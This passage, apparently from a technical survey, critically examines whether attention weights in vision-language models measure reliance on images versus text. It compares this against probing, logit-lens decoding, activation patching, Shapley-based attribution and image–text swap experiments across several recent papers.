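Some models may also use the image again in their late layers. In *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) set the image tokens' features to zero at one layer at a time in seven models. Beyond layers 18–20, this generally had little effect on accuracy. In LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, VIP-LLaVA and InstructBLIP, however, accuracy fell again when they zeroed the features at one deep layer (layer 29 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5). They call this a "review" of the image before the answer, and did not find it in Qwen2-VL or Qwen2.5-VL.

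They also compared each layer's attention over the image patches with the last layer's, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\sqrt{p_j} - \sqrt{q_j}\right)^2}$$

Here $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the shares of attention to the image that patch $j$ receives at the two layers. The distance is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps with no patch in common. If one layer divides its attention between two patches as 0.9 and 0.1 and the other as 0.5 and 0.5, the distance is about 0.32. In LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, the distance rose again at layer 29. Even if these models do take information from the image again at that layer, the last layer's map would be a poor record of which patches it came from.

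The removal tests cast doubt on that interpretation. When *VisiPruner* removed the image from layer 26 onwards in LLaVA-1.5-7B, including at layer 29, accuracy on GQA hardly changed. Song and colleagues' results raise a similar problem. If zeroing the image tokens at layer 25 erases their content, the model cannot access it at layer 29, so zeroing them at layer 25 should hurt at least as much as zeroing them later.

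Zeroing the image tokens' hidden states may lower accuracy even if the model no longer needs the image, because the tokens stay in the sequence. In LLaVA-1.5, a hidden state of zero produces a key of zero, and so a score of 0 before the softmax. If the text tokens' scores are mostly negative at that layer, 576 scores of 0 could take up most of the attention. The image tokens' value vectors are also zero, so the attention output would shrink. Song and colleagues report no control for this. Blocking attention to the image at layer 29 alone, with the freed weight going to the text, would better test whether the model needs the image there.

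### Models that receive the image at several layers

DeepStack-style models add image features to the decoder more than once. The last of these features arrive early, after the third decoder layer in Qwen3-VL and after the fourth in the original DeepStack model, DeepStack-L-Vicuna-7B, so the deeper layers of these two models receive no new image features. The extra features come from intermediate layers of the vision encoder in Qwen3-VL and from a higher-resolution view of the image in DeepStack.

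Du and colleagues used their recolouring test to check whether answers follow the features at the decoder's input or those added later. In DeepStack, 63% of the answers changed when only the later features came from the recoloured photograph, and 5% when only the input features did. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, the answers followed the input features, and none changed with the later ones. The answers of Granite Vision, IBM's model of this type, leaned weakly towards the later features.

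The balance between the input and the later features also depends on the quality of the image at the input. In one test on Qwen3-VL-32B, the later features showed stripes in a different direction from those at the input. The later features changed 20% of the answers about the stripes when the input was clear and 81% when it was slightly blurred. Without this conflict, the model answered every question correctly in both cases, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

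When sources of image features conflict, one source can decide the answer even if the model could answer without it. The table gives accuracy, in percent, for questions about objects' attributes in about 1,000 GQA images.

| Model | All features | Later features set to zero | Input features set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.50 | 72.20 | 54.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.75 | 71.90 | 67.60 |
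| DeepStack-L-Vicuna-7B | 79.50 | 77.85 | 76.05 |
| Granite Vision 4.1-4B | 73.27 | 51.60 | 11.66 |

DeepStack loses less than two points without the later features, although its answers follow them when they conflict with the features at the input. In exploratory runs on questions about documents, the loss was larger, at about 9.5 points. The results also depend on what replaces the missing features. When Du and colleagues used average features at the input instead of zeros, Granite scored 69.77% and DeepStack 29.35%. A low score can therefore result from an unfamiliar replacement as well as from missing information.

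Qwen3-VL and DeepStack add the later visual features to image tokens that already carry the input features. A last-layer attention weight on such a token applies to both sets of features together, so it cannot show which view of the image the model used for its answer. This is less of a problem when comparing attention to image and text, because all the visual features have entered the image tokens long before the last layer.

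## What hidden states and single components show about where the answer forms

Blocking attention shows which links between positions an answer depends on, but not in which layers "red" becomes more likely than "blue". To find out, researchers examine the hidden state at the last position layer by layer. They also replace the output of a single attention block, MLP block or head and record how the answer changes.

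### Two ways to read a hidden state

Layer-wise decoding, also called the logit lens, treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one. The researcher multiplies the last position's state after layer $\ell$ by the output matrix $U$ and applies the softmax:

$$P^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(U h_n^{\ell})$$

For the photograph of the red car, this might give "red" a probability of 0.02 at layer 10 of 32, 0.45 at layer 20 and 0.85 at layer 32. The method needs no training, and its results are ordinary words.

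The model may already represent the colour at layer 10 even if the probability of "red" is low there. Training fits the output matrix to states from the last layer, so an earlier state may hold the colour in a form that the matrix does not translate into "red". The colour may also still be at another position, such as the question token "car". If the probability of "red" is high, such as 0.45, the cause could be the photograph or the many red cars in the training data.

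Probing replaces the output matrix with a small classifier that the researcher trains on hidden states. A linear probe for colour learns one vector per colour and predicts the colour whose vector best matches the state. It can find information that the output matrix misses, but the model may never use that information. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) warn in *V-SEAM* that results depend on the probe's design and that a probe can succeed through spurious correlations.

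What a probe tests also depends on its target. Predicting the correct answer tests whether the evidence is present, while predicting the model's own answer tests whether that answer has already formed, right or wrong.

### A visual answer that loses its lead

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, used layer-wise decoding to study what happens when an image and a text disagree. They collected 5,969 questions about photographs and had GPT-4o write two short, nearly identical descriptions for each, one of which contained a false statement about what the question asked. In one example, the photograph shows a yellow banana next to brown doughnuts, and the false description says the banana is brown.

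At each layer, they compared the probability of the visual answer with that of the textual answer:

$$\mathrm{MDR}^{\ell} = \log \frac{P^{\ell}(\text{visual answer})}{P^{\ell}(\text{textual answer})}$$

They call this log-ratio the Modal Dominance Ratio. It is 1.1 if "yellow" has a probability of 0.30 and "brown" 0.10, but also if the probabilities are 0.0003 and 0.0001, so a clearly positive value can occur even when the model is unlikely to produce either word.

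LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has 32 layers, answered "brown" in the banana example. The log-ratio peaked around layer 15, and by layers 19–21 "yellow" was the most probable word in the vocabulary. After layer 21 the log-ratio turned negative, and "yellow" fell to about tenth place. Li and colleagues call this pattern late-layer textual override. The table shows the averages for the same model.

| Description | Model's answer | Log-ratio across the layers | Direction of the main shift |
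|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Correct | Positive throughout | Towards the visual answer in 91% of cases |
| False | Follows the image | Positive throughout | Towards the visual answer in 89% |
| False | Follows the text | Positive, then negative in the late layers | Towards the textual answer in 85% |

Li and colleagues located the main shift by finding the largest change in word probabilities from one layer to the next, excluding the early layers, where the probabilities are still widely spread. They then subtracted the average log-ratio before the shift from the average after it.

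Part of this result follows from how they sorted the cases. When the model follows the text, the textual answer wins at the last layer, so the log-ratio there must be negative. This tends to make an average that includes the last layers lower than an average over only the earlier layers. When the description is accurate, the image and text support the same answer, so a shift towards that answer may not come from the image. The stronger evidence is that the visual answer was ahead in the middle layers of cases where the model eventually failed.

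Even that lead may arise simply because the original answer is a more likely word than the false one. The ratio is already positive in the early layers, when the last position may have received little information from the image. Running the same questions without the image would show how much of the lead comes from the words.

Li and colleagues also tried to exclude questions the models could not answer. They kept only those that a model answered correctly in all five attempts when given the accurate description. But that description states the answer, so a model could pass this test without using the image.

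### Restoring the earlier answer

If a late layer discards a correct answer, an earlier layer's scores should help to recover it. Li and colleagues tested this with a decoding method that mixes the scores at the shift, $z^{\text{shift}}$, with the final scores, $z^{L}$:

$$z' = (1-\lambda)\,z^{L} + \lambda\,z^{\text{shift}}, \qquad \lambda = p_{\text{shift}} \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{p_{L}}{p_{\text{shift}}}\right)\right)$$

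Here $p_{\text{shift}}$ is the probability of the top word at the shift, and $p_L$ is the same word's probability at the last layer. If "yellow" falls from 0.60 to 0.06, $\lambda$ is 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the earlier scores count for slightly more than the final ones. If "yellow" keeps its probability, $\lambda$ is zero and the final scores stay the same.

When the models always chose the most probable token, accuracy on the questions with false descriptions rose in all five, by 1.8 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 7.2 points in LLaVA-1.6-7B. The largest gain in any test was 9.4 points, for InstructBLIP on a set of yes/no questions with misleading text, when the model sampled its tokens instead.

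These gains show that the earlier scores contain useful information that the final scores have partly lost. They don't show that text caused the loss, since the method also raised InstructBLIP's F1 score from 80.0 to 85.4 on POPE, which contains no misleading descriptions. LLaVA-1.6-7B still answered about half of the conflict questions incorrectly after the correction.

The shift's median location was 75% of the way through the network, or about layer 24 of 32. Taking the earlier scores from that depth for every prediction, instead of locating the shift each time, lowered LLaVA-1.6-7B's accuracy from 49.5% to 45.9%. The deciding change therefore seems to happen at different depths for different questions, usually well before the last layer.

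The log-ratio does not show which part of the layer caused the change. The softmax denominators cancel, so the log-ratio equals the difference between the two answers' scores, and both attention and MLP blocks contribute to those scores. The study's curves show only the running total of these contributions, so if the lead of "yellow" falls from 1.5 after layer 20 to −0.5 after layer 32, late attention may account for nearly all of the fall or almost none of it.

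Li and colleagues suggest that deep layers retain strong linguistic biases from training on text. That alone doesn't explain the answer "brown" in the banana example, since texts usually describe bananas as yellow. "Brown" must have come from the description, and attention must have carried it towards the last position at some layer. If this happened in the late layers, a high text share there would correctly indicate reliance on the text. If it happened earlier, and MLP blocks later made "brown" the leading answer, late attention might not show that reliance.

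### When the model's choice becomes predictable

In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) used probes to find the depth at which a preference for one modality appears in omni-modal models, which accept text, images and sound. Each test input combined a sentence, a picture and a sound, each about a different thing. The models then chose which of three options, one for each modality, best described what the input was mainly about.

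Eight of the ten models chose the picture's option more than half the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 82% of cases. The other two, Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 and Qwen3-Omni, each chose the text's option in 52% of cases. So not all multimodal models prefer text when it conflicts with the picture.

Yan and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer of the open models to predict the modality of the model's choice from the hidden state at the last position. In the first 30% of the layers, accuracy was roughly 30–55% (chance is 33%). Accuracy rose sharply between 40% and 70% of the depth, reaching about 90% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and began to fall after 80%. In that model, which has 28 layers, the three groups of hidden states were most clearly separated at layer 24 and overlapped more at layer 28.

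Yan and colleagues attribute the late decline to the model turning its internal representation into an output. This is plausible because the options appeared in random order, so a model that answers with a letter has to convert "the picture's option" into "B" for one input and "A" for another. Once the hidden state mainly represents the letter, a probe has less information about the modality to detect. The last layer can therefore be a worse place to measure a modality preference, even though the output is computed directly from it.

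Tang, Liu and Yen (2026), in *EgoArgus*, trained probes to predict which of four answer options a model would choose. The questions were about first-person videos accompanied by dialogue that sometimes contradicted them. In three models with 36 layers, probe accuracy jumped at layer 25, from 60.0–69.5% to 93.5–97.0%, and peaked at layers 31–34. In Qwen3.5-2B, it jumped from 49.5% at layer 15 to 94.5% at layer 16.

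These jumps may mark the point where the model turns a choice it has already made into an option letter, rather than the point where it chooses between video and dialogue. Accuracy before the jump was well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the hidden states already contained some information about the final choice.

When the dialogue contradicted the video, Qwen3.5-2B answered only about 16% of the questions correctly, yet the probe predicted its answers with 100% accuracy at layer 16. The probe therefore shows that the model had settled on an answer, but not whether it had used the video.

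Yan and colleagues applied their probes, which were not trained on POPE, to that benchmark's questions about absent objects, and used the predicted preference for text as a warning of a false "yes". For three models, the AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.99, compared with about 0.5 for a probe on the first layer. The probes therefore captured something that extends beyond the artificial conflicts. Yan and colleagues describe modality preference as a cause of these errors, but the test shows only a correlation, because they did not change the preference and observe the effect on the answers.

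### Predicting whether an answer will be right

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states with attention weights as predictors of failure on questions that require outside knowledge, such as which country a pictured building is in. They tested whether each model recognised the pictured entity and, if so, whether it answered correctly. They trained probes to predict both outcomes before the model generated its answer.

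The table shows linear-probe results averaged over Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, multiplied by 100. A perfect probe scores 100, while the score for guessing depends on how common the outcome is.

| Input to the probe | Entity recognised | Answer correct after recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the final image token | 86.7 | 36.0 |
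| Hidden states of the last eight prompt tokens | 79.4 | 62.7 |
| Attention weights from those eight tokens to nearby tokens | 79.4 | 50.5 |
| Random guessing | 74.5 | 29.6 |

The hidden states of the last eight tokens were clearly more useful than their attention weights for predicting a correct answer. Adding the attention weights to the hidden states lowered the score to 55.3. However, Vo and colleagues used only attention to a window of four preceding tokens, so their comparison provides little evidence about attention to the image, which usually lies much further back in the prompt.

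The final image token's hidden state was the best guide to recognition but a poor guide to the answer. In a model that receives the image first, this token cannot draw on the question, so its hidden state may show what the picture contains but not which fact the user wants. A probe on this state also separated deliberately degraded pictures from pictures of unfamiliar entities almost perfectly, scoring 97.0. It could do this just by detecting blur or noise, regardless of how the model uses the picture.

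Each probe combined hidden states from four depths, from the end of the network back to about the twelfth-to-last layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, that range begins around layer 17. The comparison therefore supports reading hidden states from the later part of the network, but it does not isolate the last layer.

Vo and colleagues found that models got 13–21% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and dataset, until the question named the entity. The models had recognised the entity and could supply the fact, but they did not connect the two. Earlier studies that the paper discusses attribute such failures to the model recognising the entity too late, after the layers that would have recalled the fact. If so, image information can reach the last position and still arrive too late to be useful.

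### Why "language-unique" does not mean "without the image"

In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu and colleagues classed about 82% of the predictive information at LLaVA's final layer as "language-unique", a label that refers to the position of the information, not to its origin. Their method first averages the hidden states of all image tokens into one vector, $X_V$, and those of the question tokens into another, $X_L$. It then divides what the two vectors together reveal about a target $Y$ into four parts:

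$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

$R$ is redundant information, which either vector supplies alone. $U_V$ is available only from the image tokens, $U_L$ only from the question tokens, and $S$, the synergy, only from the two together. If a question asked for the colour of a car, $X_L$ might hold only the identity of the object asked about, and $X_V$ only the colours of all the objects. Neither vector would give the car's colour by itself, so the information about that colour would count as $S$.

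In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, the image-only part was largest in the first layers and then declined. The question-only part rose steeply from around layer 19. The table gives the final-layer estimates in bits. The synergy shares are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Question type | Total information | Language-unique | Language-unique share | Synergy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of attribute | 19.03 | 14.18 | 74.5% | 9.0% |
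| Choice of category | 31.99 | 15.40 | 48.1% | 11.1% |
| Choice of relation | 20.11 | 18.83 | 93.6% | 3.2% |
| Comparison of attributes | 25.60 | 24.54 | 95.9% | 3.2% |
| Logical question | 13.62 | 12.62 | 92.7% | 2.6% |
| Location | 23.32 | 22.70 | 97.3% | 2.5% |

This comparison puts the image tokens at a disadvantage because they cannot include information from the question, and averaging hundreds of patches obscures the colour of a small object. The image-only figure would therefore probably be low even if every answer depended entirely on the photograph.

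The model also doesn't use the question tokens' final-layer states to predict the answer. Unless the average for the question includes the last position, the 82% reflects information at the end of the network that doesn't affect the output.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the language-unique information came from the image by blocking the question tokens' attention to the image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. The information rose from 27.98 to 30.63 bits on location questions and from 21.48 to 23.14 bits on choices of relation, and changed by less than 4% in the other four types. It should have fallen sharply if most of it had come through that path.

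They interpret the increases as compensation by the model. But question tokens that can't access the image can't take visual evidence from it, so the measure must also reflect something else. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much of the 82% was visual. The experiments that measured how blocking affected the answers are better evidence that image content passes through the question tokens.

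### Checking the estimates

If the target is a discrete answer, as the paper's main text describes it, the values in bits cannot be taken literally. Information about an answer cannot exceed the answer's entropy, which is at most $\log_2 K$ bits for $K$ possible answers. The 24.54 bits for comparisons would therefore require at least 24 million possible answers. LLaVA's vocabulary contains about 32,000 tokens, which limits the entropy of a single token to about 15 bits. The answers to 1,000 questions would have an entropy of about 10 bits if they were all different.

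An appendix describes the target differently, as the score of the correct answer. A score is a continuous number, so this limit would not apply. The estimate would still be hard to believe. For two variables with correlation $\rho$, the method uses:

$$I = -\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$$

For one such pair to reach 24.54 bits, $1-\rho^2$ would have to be about $1.7 \times 10^{-15}$. The correlation would then be almost perfect, far stronger than one would expect from compressed hidden states.

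The figures are also inconsistent with each other. The appendix defines $R$ as the smaller of the information in the image tokens and the information in the question tokens. It then subtracts $R$ from each to get $U_V$ and $U_L$, so at least one of these must be zero, but in the final-layer results both are positive for five of the six question types.

The paper states that synergy stays below 2%, but average synergy is 1.28 bits out of 22.28, or nearly 6%, and it exceeds 2% for every question type. The discrepancy matters because the low figure supports the claim that the models translate images into language instead of combining the two. A 6% share is still small, but the estimator's other problems make it unwise to rely on the difference.

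Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values and place more weight on the trends. The trends in the two LLaVA models agree closely, with an average correlation of 0.96. This agreement suggests that the trends are not just random error, but a flaw in the method could produce the same trend in both models.

### What attention blocks and MLP blocks contribute

Activation patching tests the effect of a single block. Wang, Hu and Jiang used it on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B with questions from GQA. For each photograph, they made an edited copy that differed in one relevant detail, such as a green object in place of a red one. They discarded about 10% of the edits as faulty and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly with the original and wrongly with the edited copy.

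They then ran the model on the edited copy but replaced the output of one attention or MLP block, at the affected tokens, with its output for the original photograph. The effect of block type $\tau$ at layer $\ell$ is:

$$\Delta_{\tau}^{\ell} = z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{edited}}$$

Here $z$ is the score of the original answer. If "red" scores 4 with the green car and 7 after the researcher restores one attention block, the effect of that block is 3. Unlike a probe, this test shows that the restored information can change the answer.

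Wang and colleagues conclude that attention blocks mainly pick up visual cues such as colour, while MLP blocks play a key part in producing the final decision. They associate objects with layers 5–10, and attributes and relations with layers 9–15. Both ranges lie in the first half of these 32-layer models, so the visual cues enter the computation long before the last layer.

This division of roles, like the results for pictures that people can see in two ways, suggests that late layers can determine the answer without their attention supplying the deciding information.

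However, Wang and colleagues' patching does not show what the last layer's attention does, because they patched image and question tokens, whose last-layer outputs cannot affect the answer. A fair test would have to patch the last position.

### Single heads and their effect on the answer

Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of each attention head by replacing its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. A head was helpful if replacing its output lowered that probability on questions the model usually gets right, for example from 0.85 to 0.70, and harmful if doing so raised it on questions the model gets wrong, for example from 0.10 to 0.18.

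The helpful heads differed between questions about objects, attributes and relations, while the harmful ones were largely the same for all three. An image attention share averaged over heads doesn't show which heads help with a given question. Two heads that each give the image 0.4 of their attention add equally to the average, even if one raises the probability of the right answer and the other lowers it.

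*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* reduces this problem by weighting heads by their estimated effect, but such estimates depend on how the researcher removes a head. Wang and colleagues draw a head's replacement from heads whose outputs the model normally processes with different weights, so the replacement may introduce a disturbance of its own as well as remove the original contribution.

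They then multiplied the outputs of helpful heads by a factor between 1 and 2 and those of harmful heads by a factor between 0 and 1. Accuracy improved in both models on three benchmarks. Multiplying a head's output doesn't change its attention weights, so the same attention pattern can contribute more or less to the answer.

Tang and colleagues instead changed the attention weights themselves. While Qwen3.5-2B generated answers, they added a constant to the scores of all visual tokens before the softmax. Adding 5 multiplies the weight of a visual token relative to a text token by about 148, and subtracting 5 divides it by the same factor. A head that gave the video 10% of its attention would give it 94% after the addition and less than 0.1% after the subtraction.

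Accuracy differed by less than two percentage points between these settings in all five kinds of question. When the dialogue contradicted the video, accuracy was 16.5% with the addition and 15.9% with the subtraction. Individual answers may have changed without affecting the averages, and the question tokens may already have contained information from the video before the change was applied. Adding 10 had a large, mostly harmful effect. Accuracy on questions that required both video and dialogue fell to 36.8%, compared with 68.2% after adding 5, while accuracy with contradictory dialogue rose only to 18.5%.

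## Whether attention shares agree with tests on the model's inputs

A researcher can check an attention reading without looking inside the model, by changing or removing the photograph and seeing whether the answer changes. This measures modality reliance directly. But researchers can change an input in several ways, and each implies a different definition of reliance, so an attention share may agree with one test and not another.

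### What each test counts as reliance

In a removal test, the researcher deletes the image or the text, or replaces it with a blank, and measures the drop in accuracy or in the answer's score. In a counterfactual replacement test, the researcher swaps in different content, such as a blue car in place of a red one, and measures the change in the answer. In a conflict test, the researcher gives the model an image and a text that support different answers and records whether the model's answer matches the image or the text.

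Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for an outcome among the players who produced it. Here the players are parts of the input. For an image $I$ and a text $T$, let $v$ be the answer's score when the model receives only the parts in brackets. The image's Shapley value is:

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(I) - v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(I,T) - v(T)\right]$$

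This averages the image's contribution when it comes first with its contribution when the text is already there. A related method, the Shapley–Taylor decomposition, keeps the interaction between the two as a separate term:

$$\Phi_I = v(I) - v(\varnothing), \qquad \Phi_{IT} = v(I,T) - v(I) - v(T) + v(\varnothing)$$

The table applies these measures to two invented cases. In the redundant case, the photograph shows a red car and a caption also describes it as red. In the joint case, the photograph shows several cars, and only the text specifies which car the question is about.

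| | Redundant | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "red" with neither modality | 0 | 0 |
| With the image only | 3 | 0 |
| With the text only | 3 | 0 |
| With both | 3 | 3 |
| **Loss when the image is removed** | 0 | 3 |
| **Shapley value of the image** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Image term $\Phi_I$** | 3 | 0 |
| **Interaction term $\Phi_{IT}$** | −3 | 3 |

In the redundant case, removing either modality alone suggests that the model doesn't use it, because the other still supplies the answer. The Shapley value is the same in both cases, although the image is dispensable in one and essential in the other. The interaction term, however, is negative when the two modalities repeat each other and positive when the answer needs both.

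### MM-SHAP and the trouble with accuracy

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, applied Shapley values to individual words and image patches. They hid different subsets of the input, replacing words with a mask token and setting the pixels of patches to zero, and recorded the model's output each time. The number of subsets doubles with every extra token, so they sampled a small part of them. The text's share of the credit is:

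$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in T} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in T} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in I} |\phi_j|}$$

They wanted a measure of reliance on the image that did not depend on accuracy. If a model calls a red car "maroon" with the photograph and gives a different wrong answer without it, its accuracy is zero both times. A test based on accuracy would therefore find no reliance on the image, even though the model may have taken "maroon" from it.

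Accuracy-based tests had also contradicted one another. One earlier study exchanged images and captions and found that text mattered more in every model, while another hid parts of the input and found that the image mattered more. LXMERT was the only model in both studies. On questions about photographs, its accuracy was 72.5% with the full input, 31% without the image and 8% without the question. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these results reflect the task more than the model, since even a good guess requires knowing the question. With MM-SHAP, LXMERT's text share on these questions was 51.5%. When LXMERT judged whether a caption matched an image, the image contributed more for matching captions (a text share of 35.5%) and the text contributed more for random ones (62.8%).

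In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) extended the method to four vision-language decoders, including two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. Text contributed more than the image in every task. The image contributed more when the models explained an answer than when they gave one, and the difference was largest when the explanation came before the answer. This agrees with Osaka and colleagues' finding that a model needs the image for longer when it reasons step by step.

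The high text shares give weaker support than they seem to for attention statistics that favour text, because hiding a word can change the question itself. Without "colour", "What colour is the car?" no longer asks for the same answer, so the text can receive a large share even if the colour comes entirely from the photograph. The shares also use absolute values, so effects that cancel out still count. If ten words shift the score by 0.1 each, five up and five down, their net effect is zero, but they add 1.0 to the text's total. Splitting the image into more patches can inflate its total in the same way. Parcalabescu and Frank reasonably chose the patch size so that the numbers of words and patches were similar, but this choice can affect the result just as token counts affect the MDI.

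### Text dominance and the effect of removing the image

In *When Language Overrules*, Wu and colleagues compared attention with the effect of removing the image, question by question. They sorted MMMU-Pro questions by LLaVA-1.5-7B's MDI, the ratio of attention per text token to attention per image token, and split them into five equal groups. If a high MDI meant low reliance on the image, removing the image should have hurt performance least in the group with the highest MDI.

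Instead, accuracy in the group with the highest MDI (6.0 to 15.6) fell from 30% to 10% without the image. In the group with the lowest MDI (0.7 to 1.8), it rose from 15% to 20%. Sorting the questions by attention therefore put them in the wrong order, at least at the two ends. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model attends least to the image on the questions where the image matters most.

They do not state which layers this MDI covers, but it is very unlikely to be the last two. In their main results, the MDI for layers 31–32 of the same model is 15.63, almost exactly the highest value in the sorted questions. That figure is a ratio of averages, so it must lie between the lowest and highest values for individual questions, and it could equal the highest only if every question had the same MDI. The limits of the five groups imply an average between 3.2 and 6.1 per question, which falls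 between the results for the first two layers (1.91) and the middle two (8.07). The sorted values may come from an average over many layers or from a different sample of questions, but either way the result does not test last-layer attention.

**Group size.** The paper doesn't say how many questions each group has, but the accuracies in these groups are multiples of five percentage points, as they would be with 20 questions per group. In that case, the fall from 30% to 10% means four fewer correct answers, from six to two, and the rise from 15% to 20% means one more. Even if the four lost answers were the only ones that changed, four changes in the same direction would occur by chance one time in eight. Larger groups would make the result stronger, but the paper reports no error bars.

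Wu and colleagues do not give the chance level for these questions. Guessing would give 25% accuracy with four options and 10% with ten. With four options, the highest group would be barely above chance with the image and well below it without, which would look more like noise than reliance on the image. With ten options, the image would have raised the group's accuracy from chance to three times chance.

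LLaVA-1.5 always receives 576 image tokens, so a shorter text raises the MDI if the split of attention between text and image stays the same. With 40% of the attention on the image, the MDI is 14.4 for a question of 60 text tokens and 3.6 for one of 240. Short questions may also leave more of the problem to the image, while long ones describe more of it in words. Sorting questions by MDI could then amount to sorting them by length. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare questions of similar length or sort them by the image's total share of attention.

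The text-mediated route could also produce the reversed order. If the question tokens hold a lot of information from the image, a model that attends heavily to text would also be relying heavily on the image, not neglecting it.

Wu and colleagues do specify late layers in a test on video. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions and discarded half of the video tokens partway through the network. Keeping the tokens with the most attention raised accuracy from 61% to 64% and lowered the late-layer MDI from 524 to 272. Keeping a random half lowered the MDI almost as much, to 314, but reduced accuracy to 58%. The MDI therefore fell in both cases, although accuracy improved in only one.

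### Misleading reports in medical imaging

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, used replacement to test six models, two of them trained on medical data. For 10,000 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, they asked the models whether the patient had an abnormality, and for 2,000 eye scans with clinical notes, whether the patient had glaucoma. They then replaced either the text or the image with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

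Swapping the text often turned correct answers into wrong ones. For Qwen2-VL on chest X-rays, this happened to more than 75% of correct answers. Some models did far worse than random guessing, as expected if they were following the wrong report. Swapping the image had little effect. Many models still worked with the text alone but did badly with the image alone.

The two swaps are less independent than they look, because both pair an image from one class with a text from the other. They differ in which label counts as correct, so a model that follows the text is wrong after a text swap, which is scored by the image's label, and right after an image swap, which is scored by the text's. The experiment is convincing evidence that the model usually follows the text when the two conflict, but weaker evidence that it doesn't use the image when they agree. A radiologist's report also describes what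 the X-ray shows, often explicitly, so relying on it is sensible unless the report has been swapped.

Restrepo and colleagues also examined attention by modality, using the weights from each generated word to the image and text tokens after setting the weight on the first token of the sequence to zero. In the one case they present, attention to the image stayed about the same while the model wrote "yes", "condition" and "is", but attention to the text changed from word to word. They take this as support for the view that the image has little influence.

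However, attention that stays constant from word to word can still be high, since a model could draw on the same region of an X-ray at every word. The answer is settled at "yes", so the weights at the later words "condition" and "is" cannot affect it. The paper does not specify which layer the weights come from. The attention pattern is consistent with the results of the swaps, but would be very weak evidence without them.

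### Edits that change the prediction

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, tried to avoid blank images and random swaps. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), uses generative models to find small edits to the image and the text that together change the model's prediction. It then measures the model's score for the original prediction on each of the four combinations of original or edited image and original or edited text. These scores give an image term, a text term and an interaction term, as in the Shapley–Taylor decomposition above, but with an edited image or text where that decomposition uses a missing one.

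In one example, a classifier predicts a collapsed lung from an X-ray although the report rules it out. CMA attributes 86.8% of the prediction to the image, 12% to the text and 1.2% to their interaction. Removing a tube from the image changes the prediction, which suggests that the classifier had learned to associate the tube with the diagnosis. The image share can therefore be high even when the prediction is based on a misleading feature of the image.

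Hasić and colleagues tested the method on two classifiers for which they knew which modality determined the label. They trained one to report a digit in the image and the other to report a number in the text, both using the language model Gemma-3-4B. The table shows how often, out of 100 inputs per classifier, several methods gave the larger share to the modality that determined the label. Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient, KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for individual features, and InterSHAP is an earlier method that separates out the interaction.

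| Method | Image determines the label (%) | Text determines the label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 94.3 | 12.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7 | 40.0 |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0 | 97.0 |
| InterSHAP | 100 | 100 |
| CMA | 100 | 100 |

MM-SHAP attributed an average of 55% of the contribution to text even for the classifier whose label depended only on the image. The text share rose to 64.6% for the classifier that depended on the text, so MM-SHAP detected a difference but was biased towards text. If it has the same bias in LLaVA-NeXT, the finding that text contributes more in every task is less certain than it seems. Input×Gradient and KernelSHAP were biased towards the image. An attention share that disagrees with one of these methods is therefore not necessarily wrong. Hasić and colleagues did not include attention in the comparison, although classifiers like these would be a good test of it.

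They also applied CMA to a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, which they could access only through an interface that returns answer probabilities but no attention weights. The inputs were 47 dermatology cases, each with a photograph, a written description and five possible answers.

| Length of the description | Cases | Image share (%) | Text share (%) | Interaction share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
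| Short | 16 | 41.8 | 29.8 | 28.4 |
| Medium | 16 | 24.8 | 36.9 | 38.3 |
| Long | 15 | 16.1 | 52.7 | 31.2 |

The text share rose with the length of the description, but the descriptions came from different patients, and doctors may write longer ones when a photograph is less informative. The correlation was also modest, at 0.36. Lengthening the description of a single case would show whether length itself raises the text share.

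The interaction between image and text makes up 28–38% of the attribution. Attention shares cannot represent it because they divide all the weight between the two modalities. The published percentages use absolute values, so they do not show whether the photograph and the description mostly repeated each other or had to be combined.

CMA's results also depend on the edits it finds. Changing a car from red to maroon produces a smaller image term than changing it to blue. When Hasić and colleagues corrupted one modality completely, the other received 100% of the attribution by construction, even if it held little useful evidence.

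### Strong evidence or a heavy weight

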